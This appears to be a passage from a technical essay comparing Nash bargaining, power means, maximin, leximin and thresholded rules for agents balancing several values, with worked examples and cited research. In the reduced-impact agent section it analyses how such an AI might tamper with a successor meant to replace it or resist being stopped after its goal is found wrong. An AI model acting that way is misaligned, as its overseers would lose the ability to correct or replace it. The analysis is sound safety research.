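The 2 in A's score has no effect on the split, because ln(2x) equals ln 2 + ln x and the ln 2 is the same for every option. In general, if a designer multiplies all of one value's scores by a positive constant c, including its disagreement score, every option's product changes by the same factor, c^w, so the ranking stays the same. Economists call this scale invariance.

Nash bargaining can cancel enormous differences in scale between values. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 2/3 to saving the world and 1/3 to playing video games, and each score is proportional to the time spent. Suppose also that an hour of saving the world scores higher than an hour of games by a factor of 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. A weighted sum would then devote every hour to saving the world, even if that value's weight were one in a trillion. Under Nash bargaining, the factor only adds a constant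 to the total of the logarithms, so the agent spends two-thirds of its time saving the world and the rest playing games.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the same property holds for agents that learn from several rewards, so rescaling one reward doesn't change which policy has the highest product. The rescaling in Smith and colleagues' grid worlds would therefore not change the best policy under this rule, as long as the disagreement scores were rescaled too. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives an example from game theory, the price of anarchy, which measures how much a group loses when each member acts selfishly instead of coordinating. Changing the units of one player's payoffs changes this measure if the group's welfare is the sum of the payoffs, but not if it is their product.

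Scale invariance also discards information that may matter. Suppose one patient needs a drug to stay alive and another needs it to sleep slightly better, and each benefit is proportional to the dose. With equal weights and a disagreement point of no treatment, the rule splits the drug evenly. A designer who wants the first patient to get more has to raise that patient's weight, which requires comparing the two patients' benefits, as the rule was supposed to avoid.

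### The power-mean family

The sum, the Nash product and the minimum belong to one family, the power means of order p:

[(v₁^p + v₂^p + … + vₙ^p)/n]^(1/p)

Here each v is a gain over the disagreement point. Setting p to 1 gives the sum, the limit as p approaches 0 gives the Nash product, and the limit as p approaches minus infinity gives the minimum. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses this family to cover several ideas of fairness with one formula.

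Suppose A scores ax and B scores by, with x + y = R and a disagreement point of (0, 0). As *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) explains, the outer power 1/p doesn't affect which option wins, apart from a change of sign. The rule maximises (ax)^p + (by)^p when p is positive and minimises it when p is negative. In both cases, the best split for p below 1 satisfies

a^p × x^(p−1) = b^p × y^(p−1)

which rearranges to

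x/y = (a/b)^(p/(1−p))

R does not appear in the formula, so for scores of this kind every rule in the family keeps the shares constant as the budget grows. The ratio a/b, which measures how much easier A is to serve, drops out only at p = 0, where the exponent is zero. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the easier value's share approaches the whole budget. As p goes to minus infinity, the exponent approaches −1, so x/y approaches b/a and the two scores become equal.

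The table shows A's share of the budget as A goes from being twice as easy to serve as B to 2,000 times as easy.

| Order p | A's share, a/b = 2 | A's share, a/b = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 99.95% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 70% |
| 0 (Nash) | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 41% | 2% |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 33% | 0.05% |

The sum is also stable here, but only because A already had the whole budget. Orders p close to zero are fairly robust, though even p = 0.1 moves 18 percent of the budget.

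*On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (2024) gives an example with ten indivisible goods and two people. The first person values each good at 1, and the second values each at 1 billion. Maximising the sum gives all ten goods to the second person, maximising the minimum gives nine to the first, and maximising the product gives five to each.

An even split of resources may still divide the benefits of progress very unevenly. Suppose R = 100, b = 1, and a rises from 2 to 2,000. Under Nash bargaining, A's score rises from 100 to 100,000 while B's stays at 50, so A gets the whole benefit. Under maximin, both scores rise from 66.7 to 99.95.

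According to *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018), requiring that the ranking stay the same when one person's utilities are rescaled singles out the Nash ordering, just as requiring that it stay the same when one person's zero point shifts singles out the sum. A designer who uses a sum therefore needs to get the units right, one who uses the Nash product needs to get the zero points right, and one who uses maximin needs to get both right.

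### The satiable budget

The constant shares in the linear budget depend on both scores being proportional to spending. In the satiable budget, A scores x and B scores 10 ln(1 + y), so the rule maximises (R − y) × 10 ln(1 + y). Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

R − y = (1 + y) ln(1 + y)

This has no simple solution for y, but it is easy to solve numerically. The last column of the table shows the weight on B, relative to A, that an ordinary weighted sum would need to choose the same split.

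| R | Units to A | Units to B | B's share | B's score | Equivalent weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 34% | 14.9 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 23 | 9 | 28% | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 77 | 23 | 23% | 31.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 837 | 163 | 16% | 51.0 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 918,736 | 81,264 | 8% | 113 | 8,127 |

B's share falls slowly toward zero and is still about 5 percent at R = 1 billion. B's allocation keeps growing, whereas the equal-weight sum never gives B more than 9 units. Below R = 32, however, B gets less under Nash bargaining than under the equal-weight sum, which gives B the entire budget up to R = 9.

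The rule divides resources according to the percentage change in each side's score when its spending rises by 1 percent. When B has 23 units, a 1 percent increase in its spending raises its score by about 0.3 percent, while the same increase for A always raises A's score by 1 percent. B therefore gets about 0.3 units for each unit that A gets. As B's score levels off, that percentage falls and so does B's share.

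This can also produce a lopsided split in B's favour. With A's score capped at 1,000, as in the previous section, Nash bargaining gives B 89 percent of a million-unit budget, compared with 73 percent under the sum. A still scores 991, so the uneven split lowers its score only slightly, but neither rule would give a designer an outcome in which both values keep a large share of the resources.

The equivalent weights in the table equal A's gain divided by B's gain at the chosen split. They illustrate a general result that is one of the better arguments for the rule. Suppose the feasible set is convex, every value can gain something, and each value is measured in units that make its gain at the Nash solution equal to 1. Then an equal-weight sum and maximin also select the Nash solution.

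When a gain is close to 1, a small change in it changes its logarithm by almost the same amount. The Nash solution maximizes the total of the logarithms, so no small move away from it can raise the sum of the gains at a positive rate. Because the feasible set is convex, larger moves can't raise the sum either. The lowest gain can't exceed 1, since the sum would then be higher. Somebody who cares about both the total and the worst-off value, and has no independent way to compare the values' units, could reasonably choose this point. But the units have to change as the agent grows. In the satiable budget, B's equivalent weight rises from 0.44 to 8,127, so a designer can't use fixed weights.

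### Moral theories as bargainers

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) studies how Nash bargaining performs when an agent doesn't know which moral theory is right. Each theory is a bargainer, weighted by the agent's credence in it (the probability the agent assigns to it). Splitting a theory into two identical copies and dividing its credence between them doesn't change the result, because the copies' weights, which are exponents in the Nash product, add up to the original weight. The main alternative is to maximize the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores, which requires a common unit for those scores.

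Somebody has to choose the disagreement point, as with any bargain inside a single agent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several, including doing nothing, a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with a probability equal to its credence, and the lowest available score for each theory. The last may change when the options change.

Their simplest case has two theories and two options, and each theory prefers a different option. Let the disagreement point be the worst score for each theory, and choose units so that the options score (1, 0) and (0, 1). A lottery that picks the first option with probability q has expected scores of q and 1 − q. If the agent has credence w in the first theory, the rule maximises q^w × (1 − q)^(1−w), which gives q = w. The result is a random dictatorship, in which the agent picks a theory with probability equal to its credence in that theory,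 then takes the option that theory prefers.

This result doesn't depend on how much is at stake for each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person with 60 percent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 percent credence that it is as wrong as cannibalism. This person only slightly prefers the taste of meat, so avoiding meat seems sensible. But with just these two options and this disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is to eat meat with probability 0.6.

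The rule does better when the options include a good compromise. In another of their examples, the two favourites score (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a third option scores (0.7, 0.7). For any credence between 0.3 and 0.7 in the first theory, both Nash bargaining and a probability-weighted sum of these scores select the compromise over every other option and every lottery. Outside that range, the rules differ. At a credence of 0.8, the sum selects the first theory's favourite, while Nash bargaining mixes it with the compromise, giving the favourite a probability of one-third. The sum would also change its answer if one theory used different units, but Nash bargaining would not.

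Scale invariance gives some protection against theories on which the stakes are enormous. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman, Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but knows that there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Maximizing a credence-weighted sum of the theories' values can lead her to devote nearly all her time and money to insects. If she has two options and measures each theory's gains from its worst available score, Nash bargaining gives the insect project a probability equal to her tiny credence in the theory that supports it.

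The protection can fail if the disagreement point is badly chosen. Suppose one theory has 99 percent credence and another has 1 percent, and the options again score (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the disagreement point is (−1,000, 0), the first option gives the theories gains of 1,001 and 0, and the second gives them gains of 1,000 and 1. The likelier theory has almost no bargaining power, because disagreement would be so bad for it that its gains from the two options differ by only 0.1 percent. Nash bargaining therefore picks the second option with certainty, although the agent is almost sure that it is the worse one.

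Scale invariance doesn't stop the rule from choosing long shots within a single value function either. Suppose the earlier gamble, with its one-in-a-million chance of a billion points on A, also scores 20 on B for certain, while the safe plan still scores 100 on both. Measured from (0, 0), the gamble's expected gains are 1,000 on A and 20 on B. Their product is 20,000, compared with 10,000 for the safe plan, so the rule selects the gamble even though A will almost certainly get nothing.

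### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt next consider a donor, James, who can fund work on poverty or on animal welfare. He takes seriously one moral theory on which poverty work is enormously better and another on which animal welfare work is. Many people in his position want to split the money. If each theory's score is proportional to spending, a split never has a higher probability-weighted sum of scores than both extremes. Under Nash bargaining, with gains measured from each theory's worst score, James funds each cause in proportion to his credence in the theory that favours it.

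But Nash bargaining ranks splitting the budget no higher than tossing a weighted coin and giving the whole budget to whichever cause wins. In the linear budget, an even split gives A a score of R and B a score of R/2. A fair coin that decides who gets everything gives them the same expected scores, so the two procedures have the same product. People who want to split their donations would not generally be just as happy with the coin. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this suggests that the rule doesn't capture those people's reasons. They suspect that either the returns diminish, in which case maximizing a sum can also favor splitting, or splitting isn't better.

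This indifference means that an agent with a large budget can again make an extreme choice, this time through a lottery. The agent could toss one coin, give everything to A and still have followed the rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the partial defence that if many donors each tossed a coin, their combined donations would be close to the intended split. A single agent could copy this by dividing its budget into 10,000 equal parts and tossing a coin for each, which would nearly always give A between 49 and 51 percent. But under the rule, this is no better than tossing once.

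Diminishing returns break the tie in favor of splitting the budget. In the satiable budget with R = 100, the best split has gains of 76.9 and 31.8 and a product of about 2,450. A fair coin for the whole budget gives expected gains of 50 and 23.1 and a product of about 1,150. A designer could also rule out the coin by calculating the product for each final outcome and then averaging, but, as with maximin, the rule could then reject a lottery that gives every value a higher expected gain.

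### Bundled decisions

The rule's answer also depends on which decisions the agent considers together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed budget either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

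| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny makes the decisions separately, each decision has two options and the theories disagree about it, so the random-dictator result applies to both decisions. She tosses a fair coin to decide whether to kill and another to allocate the money. Each row of the table then has a probability of one-quarter, and the expected score is 0 under both theories.

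If she makes the two decisions together, with a disagreement point of (−10, −10), the gains in the second row are 19 and 19. Their product is 361, while the product for every other row is at most 1. She therefore lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. Both theories get 9 instead of 0, because each prevails on the decision to which it assigns higher stakes.

A weighted sum with fixed units wouldn't depend on the bundling here, because each theory's score is the total from the two decisions. With equal weights and the units in the table, it recommends the second row either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider Nash bargaining's dependence on bundling a serious fault. The fullest description of Jenny's situation would include every decision in her life, which is impractical, and any smaller bundle seems arbitrary.

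Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant reply in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that the choice of bundle need not be arbitrary. They suggest that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on at the time. Almost anyone can choose among Jenny's four combinations, so she should consider them together, but nobody can settle a complete plan for the rest of their life. This answer is reasonable for humans, but it implies that the correct bundle grows as an AI gets better at planning. The AI may then reverse an earlier decision even though its values, its credences and the options in that decision have not changed.

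Another reply is that larger bundles are opportunities for trade. For example, the earlier agent, which gives a weight of 2/3 to saving the world and 1/3 to games, might find itself in any of five situations. An hour of work does one unit of good in the first, two in the second, and so on up to five. If the agent bargains separately in each situation, it always works two-thirds of the time. Across the five situations, this produces 10 units of good and 1.67 units of play, counting full-time play in one situation as 1.

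If it bargains once over the whole policy, it plays full time in the first two situations and works full time in the other three. The totals rise to 12 and 2. This dependence on bundling is hard to object to, because it makes every value better off by its own standard.

However, the wish to play games may apply to each situation separately. Somebody who works full time in the fifth situation gets no enjoyment from games they would have played in the first. The agent can represent this by replacing the single game-playing value with one for each situation, each with a weight of 1/15. Under the best policy, the agent then works 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of the time in the five situations. Total good falls back to 10, but total play rises to 2.28, and the agent plays at least a fifth of the time in every situation. Splitting a value into identical copies makes no difference, but these five values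 concern different situations. Designers therefore have to decide whether a value concerns a total or each situation separately before they can apply the rule.

### The verdict and a marketplace alternative

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge Nash bargaining inferior to at least one version of the probability-weighted sum, in which the agent first normalises each theory's scores by how widely they vary. They count its dependence on bundling and its indifference to coin tosses most heavily against it, and they think its greater resistance to extreme theories is the best reason to disagree. They are milder in the 2024 journal version, where, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, they write that the approach is not obviously superior, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

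Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a version of the rule with a different disagreement point. The agent gives each theory a share of its resources equal to its credence in that theory. If bargaining fails, the agent spends each share as the theory that holds it recommends. Because credence already determines the shares, the Nash product doesn't need unequal weights.

In their opening case, Jane has to divide her fortune between deworming pills and soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60 percent credence in a theory that rates each dollar for deworming five times as highly as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40 percent in a theory that says the reverse. If d percent goes to deworming, the probability-weighted sum is

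0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This is highest when deworming gets everything. In the marketplace, the two theories have nothing to trade, so Jane splits her fortune 60 to 40.

The result changes when the theories can gain from a trade. In another case, more births are better according to one theory and worse according to the other, with equal credence in each. If Jane gives shares f, c and m of her money to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets, the scores are 10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m. If half the money is allocated separately under each theory, the effects cancel out and both theories score 0. The two scores always add up to 6m, so their product can't exceed 9, and it reaches 9 only when all the money goes to nets and both theories score 3. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten doesn't change this allocation.

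The marketplace is less convincing when the agent can't divide its resources. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a runaway trolley that will kill two people unless the agent pushes a third in front of it. The agent has 10 percent credence in a theory that favours pushing and 90 percent in one that forbids it. If each theory receives lottery tickets in proportion to its credence, the agent pushes the person with probability 0.1. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

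They therefore offer a second version, in which the agent takes the option the lottery would be most likely to select. Under this version, the agent doesn't push. This avoids the lottery but brings back the sharp switch that bargaining was supposed to remove. When there are two indivisible options and no trade is possible, a theory with 51 percent credence determines the choice every time.

### When a value must fall below the disagreement point

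Nash bargaining excludes options that put any value below its disagreement score. Without this rule, an option that leaves two values 3 points below their disagreement scores would beat one that leaves both 2 points above, because the products are 9 and 4. With fractional weights, the product often wouldn't be a real number. For example, a negative number has no real square root.

If every option puts some value below its disagreement score, the rule cannot select any of them. Suppose the disagreement point is (6, 6) and the options are the original four plans, which scored (12, 1), (8, 4), (5, 6) and (5, 5). No plan, and no lottery over the plans, gives both values at least 6. A sum, maximin and the soft minimum would each still select an option. An agent could face this problem if its designers set the disagreement point at last year's conditions and a drought or recession then made those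 conditions unattainable. At least one option always remains if the disagreement point is what happens when the agent does nothing and the agent can still do nothing.

That option may be the only one allowed. The rule excludes any option that puts B even 0.01 below its disagreement score, even if it raises A's score by a million. The restriction becomes more severe as an agent affects more people. Suppose each person has an independent 1 percent chance of expecting to lose from a given plan. The plan then has about a 90 percent chance of passing with 10 people (0.99¹⁰), but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance with 1,000 people. A powerful agent that followed the rule strictly, with one value function for each person, might hardly be able to act.

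Lowering the disagreement point makes more options eligible, but it can also change which of the already eligible options the rule selects. The effect is largest when resources are scarce. In the linear budget, suppose B's disagreement score is 5 and A's is 0. The rule maximises 2x × (y − 5), so it first gives B 5 units and then splits the rest evenly.

| R | Units to A | Units to B | B's share |
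|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no solution | no solution | – |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 100 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 52.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 499,997.5 | 500,002.5 | 50.0003% |

A fixed disagreement point matters less as this budget grows. But if B could claim 40 percent of any budget on its own, its disagreement score is 40 percent of R, and it gets 70 percent of the budget however large R is.

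## Maximin and leximin

Nash bargaining gives A half of the linear budget however easy A is to serve. Maximin selects the option whose lowest score is highest, so it gives more resources to values that are harder to serve. If the agent can divide its resources freely, maximin shifts them to the lower-scoring value until the scores are equal. The split can be as uneven as under a weighted sum, but in the opposite direction.

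### The two budgets

In the linear budget, A scores 2x and B scores R − x, so equal scores give A a third of the resources and B two-thirds at every R. If A becomes 2,000 times as easy to serve as B, B's share rises to 99.95 percent. With R = 1,000, A gets about half a unit. Moving one more unit from B to A would add 2,000 points to A and take one point from B, but maximin rules out the trade because it would reduce the lowest score.

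In the satiable budget, A scores x and B scores 10 ln(1 + y), so the rule sets x = 10 ln(1 + R − x). The table compares the solution with those of the other two rules.

| R | Units to A | Units to B | Score of each value | B's share, maximin | B's share, Nash | B's share, equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 14% | 34% | 90% |
| 100 | 41 | 59 | 41 | 59% | 23% | 9% |
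| 1,000 | 68 | 932 | 68 | 93% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 138 | 999,862 | 138 | 99.99% | 8% | about 0.001% |

B gets the smallest share under maximin when R is 10 and the largest when R is 100 or more. Each extra unit raises B's score by less, so it takes more and more units to keep B's score level with A's. At R = 1,000,000, moving 1,000 units from B to A would raise A's score by 1,000 and lower B's by 0.01. A weighted sum would need a weight on B about 100,000 times the weight on A to produce the same split.

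A ceiling on one score also limits the other. Suppose B instead scores 100y/(y + 10), which approaches 100 but never reaches it. A's score then stays below 100 too, even if the agent has a trillion units to allocate.

A designer may want some of this. If B is a sick person whose condition improves slowly, many people would spend much more on B than on A. But few would spend 999,862 of a million units on B when the last thousand do almost nothing.

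### A reduced-impact agent

Jessica Taylor's reason for using maximin is to prevent harm. Suppose the designers of an AI don't know which value function is right, but they can list the candidates. Taylor proposes shifting each function so that it assigns 0 to the status quo, meaning the outcome the designers expect if the AI shuts down immediately. The AI then chooses the policy π that maximises

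min over v of E[v(outcome) | O, π]

where v ranges over the listed functions, E is the expected value and O is information about the world the AI is actually in.

Shutting down is always possible and scores 0 on every function, so the lowest expected score of the policy the AI selects must be at least 0. No listed value therefore falls below the status quo in expectation.

The guarantee still allows some bad outcomes. A policy with a 90 percent chance of raising a value by 10 and a 10 percent chance of lowering it by 80 has an expected gain of 1, so it can satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the AI's estimate of the status quo, which requires answering hard questions such as how likely people are to build a beneficial AI later.

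The information in O prevents a subtler failure, in which an AI that didn't know which world it was in could plan to sacrifice the second value in one world and the first value in another. Each value would gain on average, but people in the actual world would see one of them sacrificed. Armstrong defends the one-sided robot with a similar argument about what people would accept before they knew which value would win. Taylor wants to rule out this reasoning, but acknowledges that designers can't write down everything they know.

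If the list contains both a function v and its negation −v, the AI can't do better than shut down. Anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, so the lowest score never rises above zero. Taylor accepts this outcome, since the AI at least does no harm.

A designer who sets the zero points must still choose the units. Multiplying A's scores in the linear budget by ten cuts A's share from 33 percent to 5 percent. The AI then behaves very differently, but the guarantee still holds because non-negative scores stay non-negative when multiplied by ten.

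### Learning and a main goal

An agent that follows maximin can still learn which function is right. In the earlier example, the agent could take a compromise that scores 3, or follow an observation that is right three times in four and expect 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 by the correct function. That expected score is the same whichever function is correct, so it is also the plan's lowest, and the agent chooses the plan over the compromise. The agent needs to know how reliable the observation is, but it doesn't need a probability for each function. Following the observation is better than the compromise whenever the observation is right more than 60 percent of the time, because 0.6 × 5 = 3.

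This conflicts with the need for a detailed O. If the designers have already told the AI everything relevant, it can't learn anything new about the correct function from later observations. Taylor sees no clear way to resolve the conflict without weakening the guarantee.

Taylor also considers giving the AI a main goal u with a small weight ε, so that it maximises ε times the expected score on u plus the lowest expected score on the list. Because the AI can still shut down, the lowest listed value can fall below zero by at most ε times the gain in u. With ε = 0.01 and a gain of 1,000, that is 10 points. This AI might not stop when its operators discover that u is wrong, because it may already have lowered some of the listed values and could next raise them again. Taylor thinks this could be dangerous, because people might not trust the AI's calculations enough to let it continue.

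### A mistaken value and a hard one

A commenter on the proposal raised two objections. The first is that if a listed function is a mistake, and the AI predicts that people will notice and build a successor without that function, the AI has a reason to prevent or change the successor. Taylor answers that the status quo already includes people building the successor. The AI therefore won't do anything worse for the successor's values than what would have happened anyway, unless those values are missing from the list.

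This limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose tampering with the successor raises the mistaken value by 10 and lowers every other value by 2. Suppose also that some useful work raises every other value by 3 and leaves the mistaken one unchanged. If the AI does only the useful work, its lowest score is 0. If it does both, the mistaken value gains 10 and the others gain 1, so the lowest score is 1. Maximin selects both, and people end up with a successor they didn't choose.

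The commenter also objects that the AI would focus on a function whose scores are all far below the others'. Taylor's zero points remove this offset, but Taylor grants that one value may be much harder than the others to raise above zero and will then receive more resources.

The effect can be severe. Suppose the linear budget also includes a value C, and each unit spent on C adds 0.001 points. With R = 1,000, A and B each scored 667 before. Now C gets 998.5 of the 1,000 units, and all three values score about 1. In response to this objection, the commenter suggested approaching maximin only as resources grow. Another commenter wondered about a soft minimum.

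### Longer lists

A designer who fears leaving out the right value will tend to add more functions. Each addition extends the guarantee to another value but can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

Errors in the scores make the minimum fall further. Suppose each estimated score equals the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of 10 such errors averages about −1.5, the lowest of 1,000 about −3.2, and the lowest of a million about −4.9.

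Suppose a plan would really raise every value by 2 points, and the status quo counts as exactly 0. With 10 values, the lowest estimate averages about 0.5, and there is a 79 percent chance that all ten estimates are positive. With 1,000 values, the lowest estimate averages −1.2, and the chance that all are positive is about one in ten billion. With 1,000 values, then, the agent will almost certainly shut down, even though the plan is good for every value.

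An agent that knew how large its errors were could correct for them. Errors shared by all the functions would also do less harm, because the lowest score would fall less as the list grew. But errors are probably larger for unfamiliar plans. If a new plan's errors are twice as large as a familiar plan's, its lowest error averages twice as far below zero, a disadvantage of 1.5 points with 10 values and 3.2 points with 1,000. Longer lists therefore push the agent towards familiar plans, which some designers may welcome.

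### What leximin adds

Maximin can also fail to guide the agent at all. Suppose C scores 0 whatever the agent does. Every split of the budget then has a lowest score of 0, so maximin ranks serving A and B well and wasting the money equally. Leximin then compares the second-lowest scores and gives A and B 667 points each, as before.

*Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) describes a standard way to find the leximin choice. A program first makes the lowest score as high as possible. It then makes the second-lowest as high as possible without reducing the lowest, and continues through the remaining scores. No value can then gain unless a lower-scoring value loses. Some of the first applications were in computer networks, where engineers wanted to share bandwidth fairly.

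Leximin gives the same answers as maximin in the linear and satiable budgets, because only one split has the highest lowest score.

### Jumps after small changes

Now suppose that each unit spent on C raises its score by a trillionth of a point. The splits no longer tie, and under leximin the agent spends almost the entire budget on C. A and B drop from 667 points each to about a billionth of a point. Gaining even a tiny ability to help a value can therefore move the agent from spending nothing on that value to spending nearly everything on it.

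The jump occurs because leximin compares the second-lowest scores only when the lowest scores are exactly equal. Abernethy and colleagues give an example with three options that score (5, 2, 4), (2, 6, 3) and (8, 7, 1). The first two tie with a lowest score of 2, and the first wins because its second-lowest score is higher (4 against 3). If an error lowers the first option's lowest score by 0.01, the second option wins. The score on the first value then falls from 5 to 2, and the score on the second rises from 2 to 6. Noisy measurements rarely produce exact ties, so in practice the lowest score alone will often determine leximin's choice.

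Allowing lotteries can make leximin more tolerant of errors in computation. Abernethy and colleagues prove that if the agent has finitely many plans and can choose any lottery over them, a program with a small enough error at each step gets close to the leximin scores. This result assumes the problem itself stays fixed, so it doesn't cover changes such as the extra trillionth of a point for C.

The result also fails for some feasible sets with curved boundaries, even convex ones. In one of the paper's examples, the leximin choice scores (0, 0, 1), but a program that tolerates small errors can return (−0.0001, 0.005, 0.75). The lowest score is off by only 0.0001, but the highest is too low by 0.25. Even with a smaller tolerance, the program can still return 0.75 for the highest score.

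*Leximin Approximation* (2023) defines a looser standard, where an option is acceptable unless another beats it by more than a chosen margin. This makes small errors matter less, but several options may be acceptable, and all of them are if the margin is wide enough. The designer then needs another rule to choose among them.

### Thresholds

A designer can also decide in advance what score on a value counts as enough. In the version of B with a ceiling of 100, when R is 1,000,000, leximin gives A about 100 units. If the designer counts any B score of at least 99.9 as a full 100, B needs only 9,990 units. Leximin then gives the other 990,010 to A, which lowers B's actual score by about a tenth of a point.

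Thresholded lexicographic ordering builds on this idea but ranks the values in a fixed order of priority. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) gives the formal definition. Every value except the last has a threshold, and scores above the threshold count as equal to it. The agent compares options on the first value, moves to the second if they tie, and so on. If options tie on every earlier value, the agent chooses the one that scores highest on the last.

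An agent chooses among the four plans that score (12, 1), (8, 4), (5, 6) and (5, 5) on A and B, and it puts B first with a threshold of 4. Plans 2, 3 and 4 meet the threshold, and the agent chooses plan 2 because it has the highest A score of the three. If the agent underestimates plan 2's score on B by 0.01, plan 2 misses the threshold, so the agent chooses plan 3 or 4 and the score on A falls from 8 to 5.

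In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) tested agents of this kind that had a main task and a separate penalty for disturbing their surroundings. They identified a previously unreported problem with noisy value estimates. In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) explain why this problem is worse with several objectives. If an agent with one objective picks the wrong action because of a small error, it loses little, since the right action must have a similar value. With several objectives, two actions can rank almost equally and still lead to very different outcomes.

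In the test case, the agent is a trader who flies to another planet and back. It should have at least an 88 percent chance of completing the trip and, subject to that, take as little time as possible. The best policy succeeds 90 percent of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average. Another policy takes only 8.5 units but succeeds 85 percent of the time. If the agent overestimates the faster policy's chance of success by three percentage points, it switches to that policy and fails in 15 percent of trips instead of 10. If it underestimates the best policy's chance by three points, it switches to one that also succeeds 90 percent of the time but takes 19.9 units.

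A threshold can also stall learning. In some runs of Smith and colleagues' test with breakable bottles, a thresholded agent's progress on deliveries levelled off around episode 2,000 and recovered only around episode 4,000. The agent was still making random moves to explore, so every action that would finish the task carried too high a risk of breaking the safety threshold, and it stopped taking useful actions. Once it explored less, the risk fell and it started making deliveries again. The agent performed well after training, so the stall matters most where a system has to learn while in use.

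Tercan and Prabhu found further failures in agents that learn by estimating how good each action is, including agents that never reach their goal. The standard equation behind that method doesn't hold for thresholded orderings. They propose adjusting the agent's behaviour directly to improve the most important value still below its threshold, while trying to preserve the values ranked above it.

Fixed thresholds also produce an extreme choice as the budget grows. In the satiable budget, suppose B comes first with a threshold of 50. B needs 147 units to reach it, so B gets the first 147 units and A gets the rest. At R = 1,000,000, B's share is 0.015 percent.

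Tercan and Prabhu contrast such thresholds with slacks, which set how far a value may fall below its best possible score. With a slack, a traveller might ask to arrive at most 20 percent later than the fastest route allows, instead of within 30 minutes. If B must reach at least 80 percent of its best possible score, B gets about 63,000 of the million units, or 6 percent. Its share still falls as R grows, but much more slowly.

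### Maximin for language models

Standard reinforcement learning gives an agent one reward for each action in each situation. Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward can rank policies the way maximin over several rewards does, unless one of those rewards is always the lowest. For example, if a maximin agent can repeatedly choose between giving a point to A and giving one to B, its best choice depends on how many points each already has. Developers who want maximin therefore have to change the training procedure.

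*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to language models. The method sorts people into groups by their preferences and fits a reward model to each group. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to serve that group better.

The method was tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 playing the users. In one comparison, the training data had ten majority users for each minority user. After ordinary training, the model's answers beat the original model's answers 55 percent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. After maximin training, those rates were 57.5 and 60 percent. The minority gained without any loss to the majority, but the test used only 50 prompts, and the two groups' wishes may not have conflicted much.

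The method needs a good reward model for the worst-off group, which may be the group with the least data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the smaller experiments, in which most users want positive film reviews and a minority wants short ones. The minority had to supply about 20 percent of the data before its results came close to the majority's. They then used everyone's data to learn the features that all groups' preferences share, which raised win rates by up to 20 percent. They call maximin the de facto approach to fairness between groups with different preferences, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the work connecting such methods to social choice is not yet settled practice.

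Training only on the lowest reward also discards every other group's reward at each step, and learning may stall once the worst-off group improves, as Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) point out in *APPA*. They instead give every group some weight, with more for groups that have done badly so far. A group whose past average is 0.1 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets about 2.7 times the weight. On opinion surveys with three small models, this improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28 percent compared with a plain average. Overall results were better than under maximin in most configurations.

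Developers can also apply maximin after training. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of each answer as a game against an opponent who sets the weights on the objectives to make the total as low as possible. The best reply is the maximin choice. In the linear budget example, the opponent gives A a weight of 1/3 and B a weight of 2/3, so every split has the same total. If the split departed from maximin, the opponent could lower the total by changing the weights. With up to ten objectives, the researchers' method achieved a higher worst-case reward than the alternatives they tested.

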